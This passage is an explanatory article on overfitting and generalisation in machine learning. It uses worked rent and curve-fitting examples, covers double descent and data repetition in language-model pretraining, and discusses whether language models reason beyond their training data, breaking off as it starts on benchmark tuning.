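# Overfitting and how far an AI model's reasoning generalises beyond its training data

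## Training data, test data and the distribution they come from

An overfitted model matches its training examples so closely, including their accidental features, that it does worse than it could on new examples of the same kind. Statisticians worried about this long before there were language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. In general arguments about AI, people often use "overfitting" to make a bigger claim, that a language model can handle only what resembles its training data and cannot reason through anything else. That may be true or false of a given model, but it is a different claim from the statistical one, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

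### A model and its errors

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine what it predicts for each input. The simplest useful model for predicting a flat's monthly rent from its floor area is a straight line, rent = a × area + b, where a and b are the parameters. Training is the search for values of a and b that give good predictions for flats whose rents are already known. A large language model is also a function of this kind, but it has billions of parameters and takes text as its input.

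A computer can search for good predictions only once "good" is expressed as a number. A loss function takes a prediction and the true answer and returns a penalty. For rents, the penalty could be the difference in euros. For questions with one right answer, it could be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate.

Say the training data are 200 flats in one city. The average loss over those 200 is the sample error. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, uses the term "empirical risk" for it and defines it this way:

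Rₛ(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f is the model, s is the sample, n is the number of examples in it (200), x₁ is the floor area of the first flat, f(x₁) is the rent the model predicts for it and y₁ is the rent the tenant actually pays. People want the model to predict rents they don't already have, so they care about the population error, R(f), which is the average loss over all the flats the model could be used on, with common kinds of flat counting for more than rare ones. A population, together with how often each kind of example occurs in it, is called a distribution, and the one the training data came from is the training distribution.

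The generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors:

generalisation gap = R(f) − Rₛ(f)

A gap of €40 means that the model's predictions are €40 worse, on average, for new flats from the same city than for the flats in its training data. (Some authors subtract the other way round, among them those of *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, so it is worth checking the sign before comparing figures.)

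It is tempting to treat the gap as a score for overfitting. Invented figures for four rent models show why that goes wrong.

| Model | Error on the 200 training flats | Error on new flats in the city | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts a rent of zero | €900 | €900 | €0 |
| Straight line | €85 | €90 | €5 |
| Gently bending curve | €40 | €80 | €40 |
| Curve through every training point | €0 | €240 | €240 |

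The last model is the overfitted one. With enough adjustable terms, a curve can pass through all 200 points, but bending it to fit a flat let cheaply to the landlord's cousin doesn't help predict the rent of the flat next door. The first model has no gap and is useless. Similarly, *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) points out that an untrained neural network has a small gap but can have a very large error. In the two middle rows, the bending curve has eight times the gap of the straight line and still predicts new rents better. It is overfitted if a looser fit would have reduced its €80 error on new rents, which the gap alone doesn't show. In deep learning, according to *Generalization*, the best predictors often do far better on their training data than on new data. A model that fits its training data perfectly also doesn't always predict new data as badly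 as the last model does, because the error of very large networks on new data can rise and then fall again as they grow (a pattern called double descent).

Nobody can compute the population error, because there is no list of every flat the model might be given. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training and use them only for testing. Hardt's later book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes this split as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The training error understates the population error because the model's parameters were chosen to fit the training examples. The held-out examples played no part in that choice, and the model is already fixed when it is tested on them, so its average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of R(f).

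A model's error rate on a test set is an estimate with a margin of error. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows that with n test examples, the standard deviation of this estimate is at most √(0.25/n). About 2,500 examples bring that down to one percentage point, and about 10,000 are needed for 95% confidence that the estimate is within one point of the true error rate. By the same formula, a test with 100 problems has a standard deviation of up to five points, so two models that score a few points apart on it may be equally accurate.

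### Independent draws, and what happens when the distribution moves

The reliability of held-out data rests on the assumption that training and test examples are all independent draws from the same distribution. Textbooks shorten this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Independence means that drawing one flat does not change the chances of drawing any other. Both parts of the assumption are hard to meet in practice. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the example of taking a random sample of spoken English sentences. Even defining the population is hard, because it requires deciding whose sentences to include, from which year, and in what setting.

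Test data isn't independent of training data if it repeats training examples. *Generalization* describes two students preparing for an exam from past papers. Ellie memorises every answer, while Irene has a poor memory but picks up patterns that get her 90% of the answers right. If the exam reuses old questions, Ellie scores 100%. But Irene may still score 90% on new questions, where Ellie's memorised answers don't help. An exam of old questions therefore ranks the two students in the wrong order for nearly any purpose. Testing a language model has the same problem when the test questions appear in its training text, which researchers call contamination.

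The other half fails when the test data comes from a different distribution. This is called distribution shift, and such test problems are called out-of-distribution. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC) give an extreme case in which an adversary creates the test set by flipping every label in the training data, so "sick" becomes "healthy" and the reverse. A model with no training errors then gets every test example wrong. *Generalization* says "we would be dead in the water" without some assumption linking training data to test data.

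Real shifts are milder and come in several kinds. The inputs can change while the rule connecting them to the answers stays the same, as when the rent model is used in a district of unusually large flats. Or the rule itself can change, so that the same flat has a different rent in another city. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, also from *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drinks, whose usual name varies across the United States. A model that had learned the true relation between area and rent could still predict rents for the large flats. It could not learn the second city's rents from the first city's data, so its errors there would not show that it had learned badly.

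Suppose the bending curve, with its €40 error in training, goes to work in the second city and its error there is €400. Write R′(f) for the error on the new distribution. The whole rise then splits into two parts:

R′(f) − Rₛ(f) = [R′(f) − R(f)] + [R(f) − Rₛ(f)]

€360 = €320 + €40

The second bracket is the generalisation gap. The first, which is eight times as large, comes from the change of city. Someone who saw only the €40 and the €400 might conclude that the model was grossly overfitted, because separating the two causes also requires the €80 error on held-out flats from the first city. Defining the generalisation gap as the second bracket alone keeps these causes apart, but some researchers apply the name to the whole difference. *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification* (2021), for example, takes the population error on the test distribution and subtracts the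 error on training data from a different distribution.

### How language models are made

The training distribution is easy to describe for rents but harder for a language model, because the model is trained in stages, each with its own data.

The first stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text. Greene (2026) describes the steps in *Compression and Intelligence*. The parameters start at random values. The model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each next token. The loss measures how well it predicted the tokens that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make those tokens more likely. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss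 for that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, and the losses are averaged over all the tokens in the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The training distribution at this stage is the mixture of web pages, books and code that the developer assembled.

Held-out data work here just as they do for flats. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A model cannot easily lower this loss by storing its training text, unless the held-out code closely repeats code it trained on. The figures measure error on new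 data, and calculating the generalisation gaps would also require the training losses. The figures also come from one company's code, which is a small part of the range of text the models process.

In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples that pair a request with the sort of answer the developer wants. The third stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem, often many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is how developers produce most reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The training distribution at this stage consists of the problems the developer chose, along with the tools and the number of tries the model had. Microsoft AI (2026) describes separate reinforcement learning runs for its model MAI-Thinking-1, one centred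 on science and mathematics and another heavy on code.

The later stages of training seem to account for much of the recent progress in AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concluded that nearly all the progress in between came from later training. The held-out set was small, so the loss may have changed more than it appears. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found something similar for reasoning models with downloadable parameters. When he held pretraining loss constant, their scores on an index of general capability still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models, mainly, he thinks, because of better training after the first stage.

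A problem can therefore appear in one stage of training but not in another. A model may have read thousands of pages about programming puzzles without having practised one under the conditions of the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* may contain an example. Progress sped up on other measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not concentrated on that setup, which Epoch offers as one possible explanation.

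### Is it overfitted, and is its reasoning general?

Some of the confusion comes from the two meanings of "generalise". In the technical sense, used in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a model generalises when it predicts well on new examples "drawn from the same underlying population". In ordinary speech, a person's reasoning generalises when they can deal with a kind of problem they have not met before. The first sense concerns overfitting, and the second concerns distribution shift.

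Suppose a model learns addition from sums of numbers with up to three digits and gets 99.9% right, both in training and on held-out sums of the same size. It is not overfitted, but it may or may not be able to add ten-digit numbers, depending on whether it learned to carry or learned something that works only for short numbers. Suppose a second model gets every training sum right but only 97% of new ones, where a looser fit would have reached 98%. It is slightly overfitted, yet it may add ten-digit numbers quite well. Whether a model is overfitted therefore doesn't determine whether it can add longer numbers, or vice versa. *The Method of Gaps* (2024) states formally that a small difference between the errors on some datasets does not guarantee a small difference on others, even though such comparisons are the tool practitioners use most.

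For large language models, the second question is a matter of degree, because a test can be nearer to the training data or further from it. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) treats the distance between a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and the pretraining text as something one should know before interpreting a score. Earlier studies it cites found that accuracy tends to be higher when a benchmark's vocabulary occurs more often in that text.

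Someone judging a model would do well to put the questions in this order, since a bad answer to an early one can spoil the later ones:

1. Which training distribution is the claim about? For a language model this means naming the stage.
2. Could the model have met the test problems, or close equivalents, in training? If it could, a high score may be Ellie's score.
3. How large is the error on held-out data from the training distribution, and would a looser fit have made it smaller? This settles whether the model is overfitted. It also gives the baseline for everything after it: a model that already fails on familiar problems will probably fail on strange ones too, and no theory about narrow reasoning is needed to explain that.
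4. In what respect do the new problems differ from the training problems, and does the rule that gave the right answers before still give them now?
5. How much does the error grow when only that respect changes? This is the first point at which a score bears on whether the reasoning is general.

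## Measuring whether a model is overfitted

A model is overfitted if a looser fit to the same data would have predicted new examples better. To test for this, a developer has to train several versions on the same data, varying their size, the length of training or how strongly the training discourages close fits, and compare their errors on the same held-out data. Four data points are enough to work through the procedure by hand.

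### A line and a cubic

Suppose the true rule is y = x, but each observation contains random error, or noise. The four observations are (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), so the noise is 0, +1, −1 and 0.

A common measure of fit is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and observations. The straight line with the smallest mean squared error is y = 0.3 + 0.8x. It predicts 0.3, 1.1, 1.9 and 2.7 for the four points, which misses them by 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, so its mean squared error is (0.09 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.45. A cubic has four adjustable numbers, enough to pass through all four points. The cubic y = x³ − 4.5x² + 5.5x does this, so its mean squared error is 0.

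Halfway between the points, where neither curve had any data, the ranking reverses.

| x | True value | Line | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.25 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.03 | 1.04 |

The cubic's predictions fall from one test point to the next, while the true values rise. Always predicting 1.5, the average of the four observations, would give an error of 0.67, so the cubic does worse than a model that ignores x.

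The true rule has an error of 0.5 on the four observations, which is more than the line's 0.45, so the line has also fitted a little of the noise. Nearly every fitted model does this, and a training error below the true rule's is not a concern. In real problems nobody knows the true values, so models are tested on held-out observations, which contain noise of their own. If that noise also has a mean square of 0.5, the measured errors would be about 0.53 for the line and 1.54 for the cubic. The cubic's error would then be about three times the line's, compared with 39 times when both are measured against the true values.

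### Bias and variance

Another four observations would have given another line and another cubic, so part of this result is luck. The classical account of overfitting removes the luck by averaging over all the training samples that might have turned up. For squared error, the average error on a new observation then has three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the model's average prediction over those samples and the true value. Variance measures how far the predictions scatter around their average from one sample to the next. The noise is in the new observation, and no model can predict it.

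We can calculate the first two parts exactly for the four-point problem. The figures below are averages over the three test points and assume independent noise with a variance of 0.5.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Line | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Cubic | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The constant underfits because it can't follow the slope, however large the sample. The cubic has no bias, because a straight line is a cubic whose squared and cubed terms are zero, so all of its error comes from fitting noise. The table also shows that the cubic's error of 1.04 on these four observations is more than twice its average, while the line's error on them is lower than its average.

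More data reduces the variance. With 100 observations at each of the four x-values, the variances would fall to a hundredth of their size, and the cubic's error would be about 0.005. So it makes little sense to call cubics or large networks prone to overfitting without saying how much data they are fitted to.

The textbook lesson from tables like this is that held-out error follows a U-shaped curve as models become more flexible. It falls at first because bias decreases, then rises because variance increases. A model with enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly should therefore have an error well above the minimum. Experiments have shown that neural networks often don't, so a perfect fit to the training data isn't enough to show that a model is overfitted.

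### Networks that fit random labels

In the best-known of these experiments, Zhang and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*). A photograph of a frog was then as likely to be labelled "ship" as "frog", so there was no pattern to learn. They trained standard image networks on these labels without changing the settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their error on new photographs was about 90%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs and a thousand classes, a network fitted about 95% of the random labels.

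When trained on the true labels, one of the same networks also reached 100% accuracy on its training data, and it classified about 86% of new photographs correctly. The two trained networks therefore had generalisation gaps of about 14 and 90 percentage points, even though their design, training procedure and training error were the same.

The experiment also undermined the usual explanations of why networks generalise. One was limited capacity. A family of models that can fit only some patterns is unlikely to fit one that isn't there. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is roughly how well a family of models can fit random labels. These networks fit them completely, so the guarantee based on this measure allows a gap of any size between training and test performance. The other explanation was regularisation, which covers any technique that discourages close fits, such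 as weight decay, which constantly pulls the parameters towards zero. But the survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) points out that networks also generalise well without it. It adds that random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor, so memorising the training set was not much harder than learning from it.

Most researchers now look for the answer in both the training algorithm and the data. A large network has infinitely many parameter settings that fit the training data exactly, and training reaches some of them much more readily than others. For linear models, gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps, provably ends at the exact fit with the smallest parameters if it starts from zero. The theory is less complete for deep networks, but they seem to learn simple, widely shared patterns early and memorise exceptions later. Such patterns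 cover most photographs when the labels are true, but when the labels are random, every photograph is an exception that the network has to memorise.

When Zhang and colleagues corrupted a fraction of the training labels, the model memorised the wrong labels, but its error on new photographs rose steadily with the fraction corrupted, up to the 90% expected from guessing.

### Double descent

If networks with room to memorise everything can predict well, the U-shaped curve must change on its right-hand side. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) measured this change in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*. In one experiment they trained models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of random features, which are fixed random functions of the image that the model weights and adds up. Held-out error fell, then rose to a sharp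 peak near 10,000 features, where the model could first fit every training image. With more features it fell again, to below the bottom of the U. For a small neural network trained on 4,000 images, with one output for each of the ten digits, the error peaked near 40,000 parameters, again about one parameter for every number the network had to fit.

The cubic helps explain the peak. Exactly one cubic passes through the four points, so it has to bend to fit the noise. A function with forty adjustable numbers could pass through the same points in infinitely many ways, some of them fairly smooth, and a training method that favours small parameters will tend to find a smooth one. The bias-variance formula still holds, since it is only algebra, but the experiments refuted the belief that variance must keep growing with the number of parameters.

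In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same shape in modern networks. They trained image networks of many widths, often with up to 20% of the labels deliberately wrong, and the peak in held-out error was most pronounced when many labels were wrong. A large network's held-out error could also fall, rise and fall again during one training run. For translation models of some sizes, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave worse held-out results than training on 4,000, because models of those sizes could only just fit the larger sample. Their explanation is that held-out error can worsen when the number of training examples is close to the largest number that the whole training procedure, including its length, can fit almost perfectly.

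### When fitting noise does no harm

In the four-point problem, a curve can fit the data perfectly and still predict well. Adding a very narrow spike to the straight line at each observed x-value, with heights of −0.3, +0.9, −0.9 and +0.3, produces a curve that passes through all four observations, so its training error is 0. At 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 the curve is identical to the line, with an error of 0.03. It fits all the noise, but the spikes are so narrow that the noise hardly ever affects a prediction.

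Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020) worked out when something like this happens without anyone adding spikes by hand. *Benign overfitting in linear regression* deals with linear models that have more parameters than examples, and with the exact fit that has the smallest parameters. The inputs vary strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Up to a constant factor, fitting the noise adds this much to the error on new data:

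noise variance × (k/n + n/R)

Here n is the number of examples, k is the number of strong directions and R is roughly the number of weak ones. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.01, and the harm is negligible. With only 2,000 weak directions, it is 0.51, and the harm is large. The many weak directions serve the same purpose as the spikes, because each absorbs a little noise and barely affects the prediction for a new input.

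"Benign overfitting" is a confusing name because such a model isn't overfitted on the usual definition, since a looser fit would not have done noticeably better. Real networks mostly fall between benign and catastrophic overfitting. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) uses "tempered" for networks that lose some accuracy by fitting noise but are not ruined by it. The image networks with partly corrupted labels behaved in much this way.

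### Language models and repeated text

Language models have usually been pretrained in a single pass over most of the text, which leaves little gap between training loss and held-out loss. The loss on each passage is computed before the model is updated on it, so it measures performance on new data unless the passage also appeared earlier in training.

A model has less room to memorise when it is trained on more fresh text per parameter. According to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard recipe for making the best use of computing power is about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and developers who want a small, cheap model now use around 2,000. The second practice is usually called "over-training", which is not the same as overfitting.

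Training on each piece of text only once may become less practical. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computing power that developers use for pretraining quadruples. Developers can respond by training on the same text more than once, and each full pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to about four epochs were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. After that, according to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the benefit of repetition falls towards zero, and with further training held-out loss eventually rises again.

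Kim and colleagues produced this rise on purpose. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards, with no limit on computing power. For a model with 300 million parameters, repeating the data first lowered the held-out loss and then raised it. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem, as one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of epochs and the size of the training steps tuned for each.

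That looks like the right-hand side of the U, but the overfitting came from the training recipe rather than the models' size. The standard recipe included a weight decay of 0.1, a value inherited from earlier work. When the researchers tuned the weight decay as well, the larger models did best with about 30 times as much, and the loss fell with every increase in size. On their fitted curve, the loss is about 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion, with a limit of 3.43 for a model of unlimited size. A developer who tested only model sizes could easily have concluded that 1.4 billion parameters were too many for so little text.

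They then trained several 300-million-parameter models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Averaging three models already beat the 3.43 limit, and the limit as more models were added was 3.34. Training each model for more epochs with less weight decay lowered that limit to 3.27 and also made the individual models more overfitted. Averaging cancels errors that differ from one model to the next, so higher variance in the individual models does less harm. Kim and colleagues lean towards a related explanation, that separately trained models learn different useful features of the text.

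Muennighoff's group fitted a scaling law in which every additional epoch lowers loss, though by less each time. Kim and colleagues note that the group had left out most of the runs that overfitted. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) accounts for such runs by adding a penalty to the usual formula for loss. The penalty grows more than proportionally with both the number of repetitions and the size of the model relative to its unique text. In this formula, the model still learns from repeated tokens, but the penalty eventually outweighs the benefit.

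Overfitting also depends on what the model has to predict. Diffusion language models learn to restore text that the training procedure has partly hidden or scrambled, so the same passage gives them a different task on each pass. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports that they are markedly less prone to overfitting on repeated text than models that predict the next token, and that altering the training text in similar ways gives next-token models some of the same benefit.

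These limits don't carry over directly to the later stages of training. Several passes over the data are normal in supervised fine-tuning. For example, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 made two passes over more than two million examples. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found repetition more useful than additional examples for fine-tuning on long worked solutions. A model at that stage already has most of its knowledge and is learning how to lay out an answer, which may be why repetition does less harm.

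### OpenAI's record of loss on its own code

These experiments used small models. For the largest models, the most informative public record of held-out loss is OpenAI's, which covers its base models (models after pretraining and before later stages of training). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for using held-out loss to compare developers' models. Pachocki regards pretraining as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in little space.

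Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as losses reach about 0.68 to 0.7. A loss of 0.7 is a perplexity of about 2, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. It could store the code in about one bit per token.

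Cotra and Denain of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, date the start of the faster fall in loss in this record to February 2026. The typical probability of the correct token, calculated from the loss, grew by about 2% a year before that date and about 17% a year after it.

The cause of the bend is disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then used two years of research at once. If so, part of the steep stretch is catching up and need not continue. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape comes from how OpenAI made the measurement. Its author doubts that but mentions a possible flaw, a change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

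The tokenizer affects the measured loss because the loss is averaged per token. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 200. The loss per token is 0.8 if the tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and 1.0 if it splits it into 200, though the model predicts the passage equally well in both cases. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens. Without a correction, the switch would hide some of the early progress and make the later bend look sharper than it was. Differences between tokenizers also make comparisons between companies unreliable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns about this effect in general, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters avoids it.

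Even a perfectly measured loss curve would leave out the gains from later training, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's own curve. For example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Techkoll's Swedish-language article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of general capability did not bend when the loss did. It also gives METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

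The record is limited evidence about overfitting. It has only one number for each finished model, so we cannot tell from it whether a shorter run or stronger weight decay would have lowered the loss further. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown, which Pachocki lists among the limits of the measure, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Like the noise in the four-point problem, some of the text is unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably guess an arbitrary name that a programmer gave to a variable.

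### Reading training and held-out curves

A developer who can monitor a single training run has more evidence of whether the model is overfitted. Developers usually plot training error and held-out error over time, and the common patterns have fairly standard interpretations.

| Training error | Held-out error | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High and flat | About equally high | Underfitting, or noise that no model can predict |
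| Falling | Falling more slowly | Still learning, even though the gap is growing |
| Falling | Rising | Overfitting, at least for now |
| Near zero | Low and steady | A close fit that does little harm |
| Low | High from the start | Perhaps a different distribution: check where the held-out data came from |

The third row is the classic sign of overfitting, and developers often respond by keeping the version from just before held-out error rises. This is usually sensible, but the error may later fall again, a pattern called double descent. In grokking, a small network starts to do well on held-out data only long after it has fitted its training data perfectly. The version a developer keeps also looks slightly better than it is, because it was chosen for its low held-out error, so the final figure should come from data not used to choose it.

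Held-out loss is sometimes lower than training loss, often because the software records the two differently. Many programs average training loss over a whole epoch, including the early part when the model was worse, but measure held-out loss at the end. Some networks are also trained with random parts switched off and tested with everything switched on. Running the finished model on both sets under the same conditions removes the difference in measurement. Small changes in loss can also be misleading. When Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments from three random starting points, their estimates of the lowest achievable loss differed by up to 0.02, so a rise of 0.01 in one run may be random variation.

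Confusing loss with accuracy produces the most misleading cases. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions. Early in training, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on eight of them and 0.4 on the other two, so it gets 80% right with an average loss of 0.59. Later it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.001 on the tenth. It now gets 90% right, but its average loss has risen to 0.70, nearly all of it from one confident mistake. Because loss and accuracy can both rise in this way, someone who reports that such a model has begun to overfit needs to say which of the two they measured.

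## Working out what is meant when a language model is called overfitted

When people call a language model overfitted in an argument, they have seldom compared its losses on training and held-out text. They usually have one of four complaints in mind: the model echoes its training text, its developers tuned it to benchmarks, training optimised an imperfect measure of success too hard, or the model is competent only on problems close to its training data. Several of the writers they cite never use the word "overfitting". Each complaint contains a claim that evidence could refute, but measuring held-out loss on the training distribution settles hardly any of these claims.

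### Echoing the training text

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender and Gebru, 2021), which describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by how those forms tend to combine and without reference to meaning. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compares ChatGPT to an image file that saves space by discarding detail. He says it keeps much of the web's information but loses the exact words, and fills the gaps by estimating what lies between the things it has kept. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls what a language model does "approximate retrieval", because it rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, whereas a database looks up an exact record.

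None of these descriptions mentions overfitting, and two describe something close to its opposite. Chiang points out that GPT-3 could solve sums that appear on hardly any web page, so it was not simply memorising. Kambhampati thinks language models have "almost as much trouble strictly memorizing as we do". An overfitted model has kept accidental details of its training sample, whereas a blurry copy loses such details.

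A small calculation shows how much the two differ. A hypothetical training text contains 1,000 numbered survey forms, each with a random answer that has a 70% chance of being "yes", whatever the form's number. One model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on every form. Another has memorised each form's answer and gives it a probability of 0.99. Both are then tested on the same 1,000 forms with new answers drawn the same way.

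| Model | Loss on the old answers | Loss on the new answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives "yes" 0.7 every time | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Gives the stored answer 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.94 | 1.93 |

The first model's average loss is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.61 on both old and new answers. For the second model, a new answer matches the stored one with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and the loss is then 0.01. In the other 42% of cases, the model gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.01, so the loss is 4.61. Its average loss on new answers is therefore 0.58 × 0.01 + 0.42 × 4.61 = 1.94, much worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both answers a probability of one half. No model can have an expected loss below 0.61 on the new answers, so a language model that mirrored the statistics of its training distribution and nothing else would not be overfitted.

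*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a blog post replying to Chiang, treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. In its analogy, training removes the randomness as a factory removes water from orange juice, and generating text adds some back. In the survey, the water is which forms happened to end in "yes", and the concentrate is the 70% figure.

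Real models both memorise and generalise. Bender and Gebru cite work in which researchers prompted a language model to output personal information from its training text. This was easier with larger models. A model can store such passages and still have a small generalisation gap, as long as they are a small share of the text and storing them barely harms its other predictions.

Different parts of the echo view would need different evidence to refute them. Bender and Gebru argue that text contains only linguistic form, so a model trained on text alone has no access to meaning. A high test score can't refute that, since they allow that a model might "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding". But they also cite studies in which researchers edited test questions to remove accidental cues to the right answer, and this can be repeated with any model. A rule that relies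 on such cues is called a shortcut. It gives right answers on the training distribution for reasons that fail elsewhere.

Chiang's evidence was that GPT-3 nearly always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly but was right only 10% of the time with five-digit numbers, and its mistakes suggested that it wasn't carrying the 1. This looks like a failure under distribution shift, since long sums are rarer in web text than short ones. Chiang's condition for dropping the comparison was that models produce text good enough to train new models on. Reinforcement learning partly meets this condition, since the model learns from its own successful attempts, but something else has to identify which attempts succeeded.

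### Testing for approximate retrieval

Kambhampati, who works on automated planning, tested this more directly. GPT-4 could solve about 30% of his group's problems in Blocks World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. The group then disguised the names of the actions and objects. This doesn't affect conventional planning programs, because the structure of the problem stays the same, but GPT-4's performance collapsed. One would expect this drop if GPT-4 had been using familiar words to find similar plans.

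Newer models do much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new planning tasks in eight domains, including Blocks World tasks with up to 477 blocks. They gave the models each task twice, once with ordinary names and once with random strings instead.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
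|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1's performance collapses as before. GPT-5 loses about a quarter of its successes, so familiar names still help it. That alone doesn't prove retrieval, because meaningful names would also help a person reasoning carefully.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are good evidence that its planning doesn't depend on recalling the domain, although its written reasoning may not show everything it recognises. When random strings replaced the original names, Gemini regularly identified four of the domains from their structure in its written reasoning, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It never identified the other four. If recall explained most of its success, the random strings should have hurt it far more in the domains it didn't identify. It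 lost seven tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. Gemini could have learned general planning methods from its training text, and renaming can't show how unusual a problem would have to be before those methods failed.

Scores on older planning tests are also high. PlanBench, a public benchmark from Kambhampati's group, includes a disguised version of Blocks World. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without special help, solved about 97% of the tasks tried from this version. Newly generated tasks are stronger evidence of generalisation, because PlanBench had been public for years and its tasks may have been in the training data.

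### Tuning models towards benchmarks

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed the puzzle that models did very well on hard evaluations but made strange mistakes in ordinary use in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. For example, a model told about a bug might fix it but introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

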